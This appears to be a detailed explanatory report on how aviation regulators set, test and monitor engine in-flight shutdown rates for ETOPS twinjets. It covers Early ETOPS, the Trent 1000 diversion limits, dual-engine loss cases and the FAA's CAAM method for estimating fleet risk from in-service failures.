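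A manufacturer whose engine exceeds the shutdown rate limit can get credit for corrective actions, such as new parts, inspections or changes in procedure. The manufacturer lists these in a document that airlines must follow to keep the aircraft eligible for ETOPS. Suppose a fleet has ten shutdowns in 250,000 engine-hours, a rate of 0.04 per 1,000 engine-hours. If the manufacturer can show that its fixes would have prevented five of them, the recalculated rate is 0.02. The same kind of credit is available for diversions of 180 minutes or more.

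This is sensible engineering, but it makes the recalculated rate optimistic. A manufacturer that found and fixed the causes of all ten shutdowns would calculate a rate of zero, though nobody expects an engine never to fail. The calculation leaves out faults that have not yet caused a shutdown, and any that the fixes introduce. Boeing and GE argued that manufacturers should have to correct only enough causes to meet the limit. The FAA recognised part of the problem, replying that experience had shown the need to correct as many as possible to offset unforeseen problems. It excuses manufacturers where the cause is unknown, where no fix is technically feasible, or where the fleet's rate already meets the final limit.

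### How well does the threshold separate good engines from bad?

If a fleet flies its 250,000 engine-hours within one year, a limit of 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours allows five shutdowns. Under a Poisson distribution, an engine type whose true rate is exactly at the limit has a 62% chance of having five or fewer and so passing. An engine type with twice that rate has a 7% chance of passing.

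The same calculation for all three limits, without any credit for corrective actions, gives these chances of passing:

| Limit per 1,000 engine-hours | Shutdowns allowed | True rate half the limit | True rate at the limit | True rate twice the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 12 | 99% | 52% | 0.3% |
| 0.02 | 5 | 96% | 62% | 7% |
| 0.01 | 2 | 87% | 54% | 12% |

The test is good at catching engines much worse than the limit, but poor at distinguishing an engine just inside the limit from one just outside. A manufacturer that wants to be confident of passing needs an engine with about half the permitted shutdown rate. The test also weakens as the limit becomes stricter, because fewer shutdowns are expected in the same required hours. If the fleet has only the minimum experience, the test is therefore least discriminating for the longest diversions.

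An engine could also pass the test with a true shutdown rate well above the limit. With five shutdowns in 250,000 engine-hours, the 95% upper confidence bound is 0.042 per 1,000 hours, about twice the limit. If the true rate were 0.04, the risk of losing both engines on the ten-hour flight with a three-hour diversion would be 6.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, or about one such event in 150 million flight hours. This is a little over twice EASA's target. Wrongly approving such an engine would matter, but it would not make the aircraft dangerous by ordinary standards, and more flying would soon reveal the error.

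Errors are more likely with fewer engine-hours. If a regulator applied the 0.02 limit to a year with 100,000 engine-hours, it would allow two shutdowns, and an engine whose true shutdown rate was twice the limit would pass 24% of the time. The same problem arises in the United States when a fleet takes several years to reach 250,000 hours, because the rolling rate uses only the last 12 months. In a large fleet that flew a million engine-hours in a year, the same engine would pass less than 0.1% of the time.

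Regulators consider more than whether an engine meets the limit, and these figures leave that out. The manufacturer also has to give the regulator a list of shutdowns and other engine problems, with their causes and circumstances. A regulator may reasonably worry more about two shutdowns from one unexplained bearing failure than about four with unrelated causes that engineers have already corrected. EASA explicitly relies on engineering judgement to estimate how much corrective actions will improve reliability. This judgement may well make approval decisions better than they appear in the table, but nobody can calculate by how much.

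### Approval without service experience

Boeing wanted the 777 to be ready for 180-minute ETOPS on the day it entered service, but the existing process required experience that a new aircraft did not have. In 1994 the FAA issued special conditions, a set of requirements written for one aircraft type, that allowed Boeing to substitute extra design work and testing for that experience. This approach became known as Early ETOPS.

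The process had five elements: design for reliability, lessons learned, test requirements, demonstrated reliability and a problem tracking system. The first two required Boeing to design out causes of shutdowns and diversions, review problems on its earlier aircraft, and show how the new design avoided them. Boeing also had to validate maintenance procedures before the airlines used them, because maintenance errors such as a badly fitted oil line can also stop an engine.

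For the tests, one engine of each type had to complete 3,000 cycles on the ground, each imitating the stages of a flight from take-off to landing. Boeing's data indicated that 95% of significant new types of failure appeared within an engine installation's first 3,000 cycles. In EASA's version of the test, engineers unbalance the engine's rotors to make it vibrate heavily. They also run three simulated diversions at maximum continuous thrust, the last within 100 cycles of the end, when the engine is most worn.

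The special conditions also required a 1,000-cycle flight test for each engine type. The FAA judged demonstrated reliability by comparing the failures during testing with those it would expect on aircraft already approved for ETOPS, and could withhold approval if the new aircraft did worse.

The flight test could not measure a shutdown rate as low as 0.02 per 1,000 engine-hours. If the flights averaged an hour and a half, 1,000 of them would give only 3,000 engine-hours across a twinjet's two engines. Engines exactly at the limit would average 0.06 shutdowns in that time, and engines with ten times that shutdown rate would still have a 55% chance of having none. The FAA expected no significant failures and treated the test as a way to find bad designs. It noted that validating the true reliability would take far more data.

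The fifth element, problem tracking, was meant to deal with problems the tests missed. Boeing had to report relevant problems to the FAA promptly and propose corrections, during development and after the aircraft entered service. Under EASA's present guidance, such a system stays in place for at least the first 100,000 engine-hours, and until the fleet has shown a stable shutdown rate that meets the target. If an isolated problem does not justify withdrawing approval immediately, the manufacturer has 30 days to get a plan for it approved.

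### How the first 777 engines performed

The FAA approved three engine types for the first 777s. None of them had an in-flight shutdown for at least its first year in service. Their 12-month rates then rose to the following peaks:

| Engine | ETOPS approval | Peak rate per 1,000 engine-hours | Month of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pratt & Whitney PW4000 | May 1995 | 0.018 | October 1996 |
| General Electric GE90 | October 1996 | 0.021 | July 1998 |
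| Rolls-Royce Trent | October 1996 | 0.016 | December 1997 |

The FAA concluded that all three engines had stayed within the limit of 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours, although by its own figures the GE90 slightly exceeded it for one month. The FAA's list of early problems includes four GE90 shutdowns in the year to July 1998, which at a rate of 0.021 implies about 190,000 engine-hours. Three shutdowns over the same hours would have given a rate of 0.016, so the excess has little statistical meaning.

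The Pratt & Whitney figure is just as uncertain. Its peak came from two shutdowns in about 110,000 engine-hours, which gives a 95% upper bound of about 0.057 per 1,000 engine-hours, nearly three times the limit. But the peak is the worst point in a series that began with a year of zeros, so it probably overstates the engine's usual rate. The record is consistent with the engines meeting the target, but it covers too little flying to show that they did.

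The shutdown rate leaves out engine problems that don't end in a shutdown, though these can also be warnings. The FAA listed 24 engine problems between October 1995 and November 1998, and labelled only eight of them as in-flight shutdowns. The others included abandoned take-offs, oil leaks and cracked parts. After one Trent-powered flight had landed, engineers found that the shaft driving the engine's oil pump had sheared. The FAA noted that the shutdown rates would have been significantly higher if all these events had ended in a shutdown. For the first two years after each approval, it was concerned that Early ETOPS might have failed to identify the faults in advance.

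Both Pratt & Whitney shutdowns involved oil lines. In the first, someone had left a plastic shipping cap in the line during a fleet-wide upgrade. The FAA listed the second, caused by a loose oil line, as a repeat of the shipping cap problem. A mistake like this could easily affect both engines of an aircraft, so ETOPS maintenance rules restrict doing the same work on both during one visit.

The tests had produced evidence of several of the faults. When engineers took apart the engines from the 3,000-cycle tests, they recorded the condition of some parts as minor deviations from normal, but the same conditions later caused shutdowns or diversions in service. The FAA judged that a more thorough inspection and analysis could have revealed most of the early types of failure. The main weakness was how engineers interpreted their findings, and more test cycles would not have corrected it.

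Boeing followed much of the same process for a new generation of its smaller 737, including the 3,000-cycle engine test but not the 1,000-cycle flight test. Early ETOPS special conditions did not apply to this aircraft, but the FAA agreed to consider it for 120-minute approval after 15,000 engine-hours in service instead of the usual 250,000. The first version, the 737-700, passed 15,000 engine-hours in April 1998 with no engine shutdowns. The first shutdown came on 9 May, after about 30,000 engine-hours and before the FAA had finished its assessment. Five more followed by the end of July, and the shutdown rate peaked at 0.085 per 1,000 engine-hours, against a limit of 0.05.

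The six shutdowns had three causes, and the fleet was growing so fast that new problems appeared before Boeing and the engine manufacturer could correct the known ones. Once the shutdowns stopped, this growth helped lower the rate, because the six events were spread over more hours. The FAA approved the aircraft about a year after it entered service, when the fleet had accumulated more than 300,000 engine-hours and the shutdown rate was 0.020.

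The clean record at 15,000 hours was weak evidence of a low shutdown rate. An engine with a true rate of 0.085 shutdowns per 1,000 hours has a 28% chance of flying that long without one. By the rule of three, the record ruled out only rates above about 0.2 per 1,000 hours, four times the limit. The FAA concluded that a lack of significant failures in certification testing does not by itself ensure that a design is suitable for ETOPS. It added that a full 1,000-cycle flight test would probably not have found faults that took nearly 30,000 engine-hours to appear.

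The FAA still thought the experience of both aircraft justified Early ETOPS, because the reporting system identified problems in time for regulators and manufacturers to act. In 1994 it had intended the special conditions to make a new aircraft as reliable as one with service experience. By 2003 it accepted that design and testing could not guarantee this and provided only a starting point for managing the fleet's safety. It thought managing safety would be easier with a small fleet like the early 777's than with one that accumulated hours as quickly as the 737's.

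The FAA revised the tests accordingly in the amended *Special Conditions* (2003) for the 777, issued that October. The changes it had proposed would require engineers to take the test engine apart completely and analyse whether any abnormal condition could lead to a shutdown in service. The flight test would show that the aircraft could cope with long flights and diversions, rather than try to demonstrate reliability. The old test was poorly suited to this because, by the FAA's count, only 91 of its 1,000 cycles had lasted two hours or more.

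The 2007 rule made Early ETOPS available to any manufacturer, with design objectives of 0.02 for diversions up to 180 minutes and 0.01 beyond that. It also lets a manufacturer replace the demonstration flights with 15,000 engine-hours of airline service and a simpler flight test. As the 737 showed, that much flying reveals little about the shutdown rate. The manufacturer must still meet the other Early ETOPS requirements, including inspecting the test engine and tracking problems.

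## Have engines kept to their shutdown targets in service?

Regulators approve engines for ETOPS on limited evidence, so they keep counting shutdowns for as long as the fleet flies. The limits stay the same after approval, at 0.05, 0.02 or 0.01 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours for the world fleet, depending on the diversion time. Regulators normally delay approval of an engine that exceeds its limit. If an engine exceeds the limit after approval, they may do anything from requesting an explanation to withdrawing the approval.

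### Monitoring after approval

In the United States, Section 21.4 of the FAA's certification rules requires the makers of the aircraft and its engines to report to the FAA every month. They must list every engine shutdown except those planned for training, and give the world fleet's 12-month shutdown rate. They also report which airlines fly ETOPS routes, their diversion limits and how many hours they fly. If the shutdown rate stays within its limit for long enough, the FAA may accept quarterly reports. A company must investigate the cause of any shutdown that results from its product's design.

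When an aircraft is approved under Early ETOPS, without service experience, manufacturers must also report events that fall short of a shutdown, such as precautionary thrust reductions, difficulty restarting an engine in flight, and unexpected loss of fuel. They must report an unscheduled engine removal if the fault could have led to one of these events. For a twinjet, reporting continues for at least the first 250,000 engine-hours, and until the shutdown rate is within its limit and the FAA considers it stable.

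Manufacturers must send airlines whatever service information is needed to keep the shutdown rate within the limit, such as instructions for inspections or new parts. European regulators objected that writing the rates into this rule would put a manufacturer in breach as soon as a young fleet's rate temporarily exceeded the limit. The FAA replied that the rule only requires manufacturers to issue the information. The rule also exempts Early ETOPS aircraft from the limits until the fleet has flown 250,000 engine-hours.

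Each airline also tracks the engines in its own fleet. Section 121.374 of the American operating rules sets the shutdown rates at which an airline must investigate: 0.05 per 1,000 engine-hours for diversions of up to 120 minutes, 0.03 for up to 180 minutes, and 0.02 beyond that. The airline must then review its whole operation for common causes and systemic errors, and report the results to the FAA. A rate might be high because the airline has not yet made a recommended change or because its maintenance procedures are damaging engines, though the FAA accepts that it might also be high by chance.

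Chance has a large effect on the shutdown rates of small fleets. In the FAA's example, an airline with ten twinjets flies 73,000 engine-hours a year. If it is approved for diversions beyond 180 minutes, its second shutdown in a year puts it above the 0.02 trigger. An airline of this size whose true rate is 0.01 has a 17% chance of a false alarm in a given year, because it has that chance of at least two shutdowns. If its true rate were 0.03, it would still have a 36% chance of staying below the trigger. With 100 aircraft and a true rate of 0.01, the chance of a false alarm would be less than 1%.

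The FAA allowed for this uncertainty by promising not to revoke an airline's ETOPS approval solely because of a high shutdown rate. It would consider further action if more shutdowns suggested that the airline's corrections were not working, but would recognize that a small fleet may need a year to bring its rate down. If it found a common cause or a systemic problem, it could shorten the permitted diversion time or revoke the approval until the airline had fixed the problem.

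When a problem affects the world fleet, the FAA first asks the manufacturers how they plan to reduce the shutdown rate. If it finds an unsafe condition, it can issue an airworthiness directive, a legally binding order to inspect, change or restrict aircraft of a given type. A directive can require a particular repair or withdraw the type's ETOPS approval. The FAA can also order several corrections together when no single cause is unsafe but the combined causes produce too many shutdowns.

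General Electric disputed that last power, citing FAA guidance under which a shutdown rate below 2 × 10⁻⁴ per flight cycle was not an unsafe condition. For a five-hour flight, that equals 0.04 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours, four times the limit for the longest diversions. The FAA replied that the guidance was general and only advisory, and that a high rate could be unsafe in itself. It still dropped a proposed paragraph on how it would respond to a high rate, because it already had the necessary powers.

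### The European approach

EASA reviews its original approval through a Reliability Tracking Board, usually made up of aircraft and engine specialists. The board meets often while a product is new and less often as evidence of stable reliability accumulates. Under EASA's 2010 guidance, the meetings stop once EASA declares a product family mature. To qualify, an engine family needs at least 500,000 operating hours in a wide range of conditions, and every approved model must have met its reliability objectives for at least two years. After the declaration, the manufacturer does the monitoring and normally sends EASA basic statistics once a year.

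If a mature fleet's reliability deteriorates, the manufacturer has to tell EASA and propose a response proportionate to the danger. It can revise the required maintenance if there is no immediate effect on safety, or ask EASA to follow the problem while engineers study it. For a direct safety concern, it has to propose corrections for EASA to make mandatory.

EASA treats the shutdown target as an average for the world fleet, and warns that exceeding it "may not, in itself, trigger action". Soon after a type enters service, a single shutdown may produce a high rate because the fleet has flown so few hours. One event may also justify corrective action even when the fleet is meeting its target. This approach makes statistical as well as practical sense, because a shutdown that exposes a weakness shared by every engine can change the estimated risk for the whole fleet, while one with a known,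 isolated cause is weak evidence about future flights.

The details of this guidance may change. EASA has amended it since 2010, and EASA's *Proposed amendments to AMC-20* (2025) includes further revisions.

### How far shutdown rates have fallen

Before ETOPS began in 1985, the FAA considered 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours the best rate the industry could achieve. By 2007, the FAA reported that rates had fallen to 0.01 or lower. Halving the rate cuts the calculated risk of both engines shutting down for unrelated reasons by three-quarters.

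The FAA attributes the improvement to better designs and to aggressive maintenance programmes, which manufacturers introduced to keep their fleets within the ETOPS limits. This is plausible, because the rules gave them a strong reason to find and correct the causes of shutdowns. But airlines also wanted to avoid the cost of engine failures, so it is unclear how much of the improvement would have happened anyway. The closest comparison is with three- and four-engine aircraft, to which the ETOPS limits did not apply. Their engines improved too, and the FAA says only that ETOPS requirements "appear to have had some impact" on them.

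When exceeding a limit has consequences, companies also have a reason to argue about what counts. Many commenters on the 2007 rule asked to exclude certain events from the shutdown rate or to soften the consequences of exceeding the limit. Some of these requests were reasonable, but a narrower definition would lower the rate without making any engine more reliable. Comparisons between decades are therefore sound only if regulators counted the same kinds of events throughout. The FAA considered its 2007 definition consistent with its earlier practice.

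The FAA's figure covers the whole industry, so it does not show that every engine type met its limit. It is also nearly twenty years old. Section 21.4 requires manufacturers to send the FAA current rates for each combination of aircraft and engine, but does not require anyone to publish them. A rate that a manufacturer chooses to publish is useful, but outsiders need the number of shutdowns, the engine-hours and the dates to check it.

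Regulators, who do receive these data, can check a large fleet quite precisely. The GEnx-1B engines on the Boeing 787 run for about 7.2 million engine-hours a year, so a limit of 0.01 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours would allow them 72 shutdowns a year. If their true rate were a quarter above the limit, they would have about a 3% chance of having 72 or fewer. By contrast, an engine with twice the permitted rate has a 12% chance of passing with only the minimum hours for approval. Monitoring a popular engine after approval is therefore a much better test than the approval itself.

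### The Trent 1000 restriction

An engine can have an acceptable shutdown rate and still be unsafe for long diversions. In April 2018 the FAA cut the maximum diversion time from 330 minutes to 140 for Boeing 787s with "Package C" versions of the Rolls-Royce Trent 1000, the alternative to the GEnx on the 787. At a single-engine speed of 400 knots, these aircraft could then fly no more than about 930 nautical miles from an airport, down from 2,200.

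Several of these engines had failed over the previous year because of broken blades and seals, and inspectors had found cracked blades in many others. Rolls-Royce then found another problem, which the FAA described in *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018). At high thrust and certain temperatures and altitudes, the airflow could make one row of compressor blades vibrate at their resonant frequency, the frequency at which they vibrate most strongly. The vibration caused fatigue damage that built up and could break a blade and stop the engine.

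A diversion on one engine could create these conditions. When an engine stops in cruise, the crew normally increases the other to maximum continuous thrust and may need to keep it there for hours. The first failure would therefore make a second much more likely, especially if the remaining engine already had cracked blades.

The FAA gave airlines three days to put the new limits in their flight manuals and did not consult the public first, because losing both engines could force an aircraft to land away from an airport. The order applied to 14 American aircraft. The FAA estimated the cost at $85 per aircraft for an hour's work on the manual, excluding the cost of flying longer routes. A second directive later that month, summarised by the U.S. Department of Transportation, updated the limits.

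In January 2019 the FAA extended the restrictions to 787-8s with the older "Package B" engines. According to the directive in the Federal Register, the vibration in these engines was less severe but still unsafe. Any 787-8 flying with a different version of the Trent on each wing had to obey the limits for both engines. The FAA called the restrictions interim measures while Rolls-Royce developed a modification.

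In EASA's risk formula, the problem affects Mr, the remaining engine's shutdown rate at maximum continuous thrust. EASA based its value for Mr on fleet data for modern large engines. That average may be reasonable for most engines, but it doesn't measure the risk from a particular blade that resonates at high thrust.

Suppose a 787 flies for 14 hours with a 330-minute diversion limit, and its engines have an overall rate of 0.01 per 1,000 engine-hours. The formula gives a probability of about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ per flight hour for losing both engines, which meets the target of 10⁻⁹. If Mr were a hundred times higher than EASA assumes, the probability would be about 7 × 10⁻⁸, well above the target. (The hundredfold increase is only an illustration, since the FAA's directives do not put a number on it.)

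Such an increase would barely change the overall shutdown rate, because engines spend so little time on single-engine diversions. In a million engine-hours at a rate of 0.01 per 1,000 hours, a fleet has ten shutdowns. If each led to a two-hour diversion, the remaining engines would spend 20 hours in total at maximum continuous thrust. Even with Mr a hundred times higher, those 20 hours would add an average of only 0.04 shutdowns to the original ten.

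The formula also treats each hour at high thrust as equally dangerous, which is wrong for damage that accumulates. With a constant Mr, cutting the diversion from 330 minutes to 140 would reduce the chance of losing both engines by only about two-fifths. For example, if the chance of a blade breaking rose with the cube of the time at high thrust, the same cut would reduce that chance by about 90%, so the restriction makes more sense once engineers know how the blades fail.

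Rolls-Royce and the regulators found this problem by studying how parts were breaking. The ETOPS ground test includes three diversions at maximum continuous thrust, but a resonance that depends on temperature and altitude may not appear on a test stand. The FAA's directives mention no flight on which both engines failed this way. The FAA imposed the limit because it understood how such a failure could happen, without waiting for evidence from the shutdown rate.

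### Why both engines stop

The risk formula covers two engines that fail for unrelated reasons, but the best-known cases of twinjets losing thrust on both engines had shared causes. The table gives five examples.

| Flight | What happened | What linked the engines |
|---|---|---|
| Air Canada 143, Boeing 767, 1983 | The aircraft took off with about half the fuel it needed after staff confused pounds with kilograms | Both engines ran out of fuel |
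| Air Transat 236, Airbus A330, 2001 | Fuel leaked from a line on one engine, and the crew fed more fuel to that side | The leak drained the supply for both |
| British Airways 38, Boeing 777, 2008 | Ice in the fuel system restricted the flow to the engines shortly before landing | Same fuel, same conditions and same design |
| US Airways 1549, Airbus A320, 2009 | The aircraft struck a flock of geese after take-off | Birds entered both engines |
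| Air India 171, Boeing 787, 2025 | The fuel control switches for both engines went to cutoff after take-off | Both engines lost their fuel supply |

The shutdown rate could not have predicted any of these events. An airline could have had no shutdowns for years and still put too little fuel in an aircraft. Shutdowns from fuel starvation or birds count towards the rate, but only after they happen, and the rate does not show whether two occurred on the same flight. The British Airways engines kept running with too little thrust to reach the runway, which the definition of an in-flight shutdown excludes.

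Detailed reports are more useful here than the shutdown rate. The 2001 leak began after mechanics fitted mismatched parts during an engine change. The FAA now requires manufacturers of Early ETOPS aircraft to report unexpected fuel loss even when both engines keep running, so other airlines can learn from a leak that a crew handles correctly. The FAA considered the aircraft in the 1983 and 2001 cases extremely lucky to have landed safely.

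Independent failures still matter, and they may be rare partly because regulators required reliable engines before allowing long diversions. But at shutdown rates of 0.02 or less, they are unlikely to be the main reason a modern twinjet loses all its thrust.

Other emergencies also make it dangerous to be far from an airport. In *Extended Operations (ETOPS and Polar Operations)*, the FAA (2008) concluded that the number of engines now mattered less to safety on long routes than factors affecting every aircraft. Aircraft with two engines diverted about as often, for all causes combined, as those with more. Under its "preclude and protect" approach, the FAA tries to prevent diversions and to make sure that aircraft can complete those that still occur.

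According to the 2007 rule, cargo and baggage fires had occurred about once in ten million flight hours, and most estimates for loss of cabin pressure were between one in a million and one in ten million. Both rates are at least a hundred times the 10⁻⁹ target for independent loss of both engines. The rates are not directly comparable because most of these emergencies do not destroy the aircraft, but each can require an urgent diversion.

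Extra engines may not help in these cases. Boeing studied a modern four-engined aircraft flying a 16-hour route with normal fuel reserves. If it lost cabin pressure between about 7¼ and 12½ hours into the flight, it would have to descend to 10,000 feet, where it would burn too much fuel to reach either its origin or its destination. The FAA noted that the result would be catastrophic without another suitable airport, and required airlines to carry enough fuel for such a diversion.

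### Air India 171

Air India 171, a Boeing 787-8 with GE engines, crashed about 35 seconds after taking off from Ahmedabad for London Gatwick on 12 June 2025. The crash killed 260 people, 19 of them on the ground. Investigators found that the cockpit switches controlling fuel to the engines had gone to the cutoff position, according to The Week's *One year of Air India tragedy* (2026). The crew tried to restart the engines, but the aircraft had already lost too much height.

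India's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau published a preliminary report on the Ahmedabad crash on 12 July 2025. *Ahmedabad plane crash* (2026), by the news agency IANS, reported that the bureau was still analysing the evidence a year after the crash. In July 2026 the government announced that investigators had found no abnormality in the locking mechanism of the fuel switches (IANS, *No defect found in fuel control switch of Air India plane*, 2026). They were still examining the thrust control module. The finding about the locking mechanism makes a faulty lock a less likely explanation, but does not establish who or what moved the switches.

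The captain's father has asked India's Supreme Court for an independent investigation. On 18 November 2026 the government's lawyer told the court that the official investigation was in its final stage, as reported in Business Standard's *Investigation into deadly Air India crash in final stage, says govt* (2026). The investigators had not yet published a final report.

The crash's implications for the aircraft's certification will depend on its cause. By July 2026 the 787s with GE engines had flown roughly 25 million hours, so one loss of all thrust is a rate of about 4 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. If a fault in the aircraft's systems cut off the fuel, that rate would be good reason to doubt a prediction of 10⁻⁹ per hour. If a person moved the fuel switches, the crash would not contradict the calculated probability, which leaves out pilots' actions, but it could still lead regulators to reconsider the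 design of the switches.

Either way, the rate of single-engine shutdowns gave no useful warning, because both engines lost their fuel supply within moments of each other, which is very different from two unrelated failures. ETOPS limits could not have helped either, because the aircraft had just taken off and was too low to reach another airport.

### Engines that wear out early

An engine can cause airlines serious problems even if it rarely shuts down in flight. Pratt & Whitney's geared turbofan, which powers many Airbus A320neos, is a recent example. The airlines' trade association, IATA, reported in June 2026 that the number of grounded aircraft with these engines had peaked at 648 in March 2025. This was 28% of the geared turbofan fleet, which implies a fleet of about 2,300 aircraft. The grounded aircraft were waiting for workshop visits, spare engines or parts.

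IATA attributes the disruption to poor durability, shortages of parts and spare engines, and limited access to repairs. Durability is how long an engine can stay on the wing before it needs major work. An engine that needs an overhaul after half the expected time is expensive, but it does not add to the shutdown rate if inspectors find the wear before anything breaks. The number of groundings also depends heavily on how quickly workshops can repair engines. The same defects would have grounded fewer aircraft if there had been more spares and repair capacity.

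The 648 groundings therefore cannot be converted into a shutdown rate, and they could even lower the fleet's rate. Grounded aircraft add neither engine-hours nor shutdowns, so if airlines remove the engines most likely to fail, those that keep flying will have a better record. Passengers on the remaining aircraft would face fewer shutdowns, but the lower rate would not mean that the original design was reliable.

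Early removals also do not prove that an engine is safe. Many geared turbofans needed inspection because Pratt & Whitney had found that contaminated metal powder could cause cracks in some of their rotating discs. A disc that breaks can throw fragments through the engine's casing and into the aircraft, which is much more dangerous than an ordinary shutdown. The shutdown rate counts both events equally. If inspections prevent disc failures, the rate will not reflect how serious the defect was.

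The reasons for removing engines can be as important as the number of shutdowns. Inspectors found cracked blades in Trent 1000 engines, which led to many unscheduled removals before the FAA shortened the permitted diversion time. A rise in removals for one type of crack can be a sign of a shared weakness while the shutdown rate is still within its limit.

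## How do regulators turn in-service failures into estimates of fleet risk?

When a part breaks or a system malfunctions in service, regulators estimate how many accidents the same fault could cause across the fleet. They use the estimate to decide whether airlines must fix the fault and how soon. These calculations start from failures that have already happened, so they are better grounded than predictions for a new design. But most still depend on judgement about how often the failure would lead to an accident.

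### From failure report to legal order

American manufacturers must report certain failures to the FAA within 24 hours of establishing that they have occurred, under Section 21.3 of the certification rules. These failures include engine failures, which are reported separately from the monthly shutdown counts under ETOPS. Airlines report fires, cracks, shutdowns and other defects under their own rule, normally within four days. European manufacturers have 72 hours to report. Even so, the FAA acknowledges in its guidance on engine faults, *Continued Airworthiness Assessments of Powerplant and Auxiliary Power Unit Installations* (2003), that no method ensures complete reporting to everyone concerned.

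FAA engineers then screen the reports. They treat a failure as potentially unsafe if it would count as hazardous or catastrophic in certification, even when it caused no harm. A less serious failure can also qualify if it happens often and could contribute to something worse.

For engines, a condition is unsafe if it is reasonably expected to cause serious injury if left uncorrected, and if its probability is too high under both the FAA's risk guidelines and the design standards. A failure that occurs more often than certification predicted, or even allowed, is therefore not automatically unsafe and may not lead to an order. The FAA considers it normal for a fleet's level of safety to vary over its lifetime, and concludes that a condition is likely to be unsafe when the risk is far greater than the standards permit.

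If the FAA finds an unsafe condition, it normally proposes an airworthiness directive, takes comments, and then issues the directive with a deadline. In urgent cases it skips the comment period, and it can act before anyone has calculated the risk. After one aircraft crashed because a thrust reverser opened in flight, investigators could not readily explain the failure or why the pilot lost control. Airlines locked the reversers shut while engineers looked for the cause.

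### Hazard levels and hazard ratios

The FAA's engine method is called CAAM, short for Continued Airworthiness Assessment Methodologies. It came from an industry working group that began in 1991 by collecting ten years of engine, propeller and auxiliary power unit failures. The group sorted each event by its cause and by what actually happened to the aircraft:

- Level 3, serious: for example, substantial damage to the aircraft, an uncontrolled fire or a sudden loss of cabin pressure.
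- Level 4, severe: a forced landing, the loss of the aircraft, or a serious injury or death.
- Level 5, catastrophic: multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft.

Certification classes describe the outcome engineers anticipate, so they do not match the severity scale used for in-service events. Engineers may class a burst engine disc as catastrophic in a safety assessment, but real bursts have ranged from minor events to disasters.

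The hazard ratio is the share of failures of one kind that reached a given level or worse. The circular's data for 1982 to 2000 include 103 events in which fan blade fragments escaped from the housing of a high-bypass engine, the type on most modern airliners. Two of these events reached level 3, a ratio of about 0.02. For discs in the high-pressure compressor, three of 12 events did, a ratio of 0.25. Discs are heavier and carry more energy, so the difference makes physical sense, but a ratio based on 12 events is imprecise.

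When there have been few failures, the FAA tells analysts to be cautious in estimating the ratio of severe failures to all failures. If one failure in four was severe and the latest was mild, they add a hypothetical severe one and use two in five. If none of the four was severe, they can assume that the next one will be and use one in five. Analysts may also get the ratio from engineering analysis. For instance, if a loose propeller blade would hit the cabin only when it flew off within a particular 90-degree arc, the ratio is 90/360, or 0.25. If analysis and in-service experience differ significantly, the FAA strongly recommends using experience.

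Multiplying the expected number of future failures by the hazard ratio gives the expected number of serious outcomes. Analysts compare it with these guidelines:

| Guideline | Level 3 or worse | Level 4 or worse |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term risk per flight | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁹ |
| Short-term risk per flight | 4 × 10⁻⁵ | 4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Short-term expected events in the affected fleet | 1.0 | 0.1 |

The short-term limits apply while airlines carry out a fix. They allow an individual flight 4,000 times the long-term risk, but the cap on total events prevents a large fleet from flying at that risk for long. At 4 × 10⁻⁶ per flight, a fleet would use up its allowance of 0.1 level 4 events in 25,000 flights. If the fleet would exceed either short-term limit within 60 days without a fix, the FAA considers immediate action.

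An allowance of 0.1 expected events means about a 10% chance of at least one. The limits apply to each fault separately, so a fleet that used the full allowance for seven faults during its life would have about an even chance of at least one level 4 event. The FAA recognises this and treats the guidelines as upper limits, not targets, but it has no numerical limit for the cumulative risk.

### A broken compressor disc

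The circular illustrates the whole process with a fictional fault. A compressor disc breaks during a take-off run and fragments fly out of the engine, but nobody is hurt and the crew stops on the runway. Investigators find that the crack started from corrosion because the disc's protective coating had not been applied properly. Another 433 discs from the same facility, including spares, may have the same defect.

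The manufacturer simulates the fleet's future flying and predicts 1.3 more fractures before the discs reach their retirement age. Using past events and the layout of this aircraft, engineers estimate that half the fractures would reach level 3 and four-fifths of those would reach level 4:

- Level 4 hazard ratio: 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4
- Expected level 4 events: 1.3 × 0.4 = 0.52
- Remaining flights: 433 discs × 5,000 cycles ÷ 2 engines ≈ 1.08 million
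- Risk per flight: 0.52 ÷ 1.08 million ≈ 4.8 × 10⁻⁷

The expected number of events is about five times the short-term limit of 0.1, so the airlines cannot simply leave the discs in place. But the events would be spread over years, and the risk per flight is about an eighth of its limit, so the FAA lets the aircraft fly while the manufacturer prepares a plan.

Inspectors then find a crack in another disc, which helps the manufacturer improve its model. The manufacturer proposes replacing each disc at the engine's next workshop visit, with a tighter deadline for the oldest discs. The plan would reduce the expected number of fractures to 0.18 and of level 4 events to 0.07. The FAA would prefer a lower risk, but accepts that a faster schedule would cause significant disruption, and makes the plan mandatory. Airlines replace the last disc after four and a half years, with no further fractures.

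The clean record is weak evidence that the calculation was right. With 0.18 fractures expected, the chance of seeing none was 84%, and it would still have been 58% if the risk were three times as high. Before using the model, the manufacturer had also checked it against the past record. The model predicted 0.95 fractures to date and one had occurred, which the FAA's example treats as a sign of a valid model. This check was also weak, because even a model that predicted three fractures would have given a 20% chance of one or none.

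The inspections provided a much better test of the model because cracks are far more common than fractures. As airlines removed the discs, engineers compared the number found cracked each month with the model's prediction. The results suggested that the original analysis had been somewhat conservative.

Analysts can also use their judgement to override the numbers. In another of the circular's examples, worn wiring could ignite a fuel tank, and the analyst expects 0.045 catastrophic events in the next 60 days. The limit is 0.1, but the analyst calls for immediate action because an explosion could kill so many people. Early inspections then show that the first schedule was too slow, and the FAA shortens it.

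### The draft replacement for the engine circular

In 2025 the FAA sought comments on a revision, AC 39-8A, *Continued Airworthiness Assessment Methodologies of Powerplant and Auxiliary Power Unit Installations*. It adds failures from 2001 to 2012 to the hazard ratios, revises the definitions of the levels and keeps the same numerical guidelines. It also explains how to estimate a level 4 ratio when level 3 events have occurred but nothing worse. If four out of ten failures reached level 3, the analyst assumes that the fifth level 3 event will reach level 4, so one in five level 3 events does, and the estimated ratio is 0.4 × 1/5 = 0.08.

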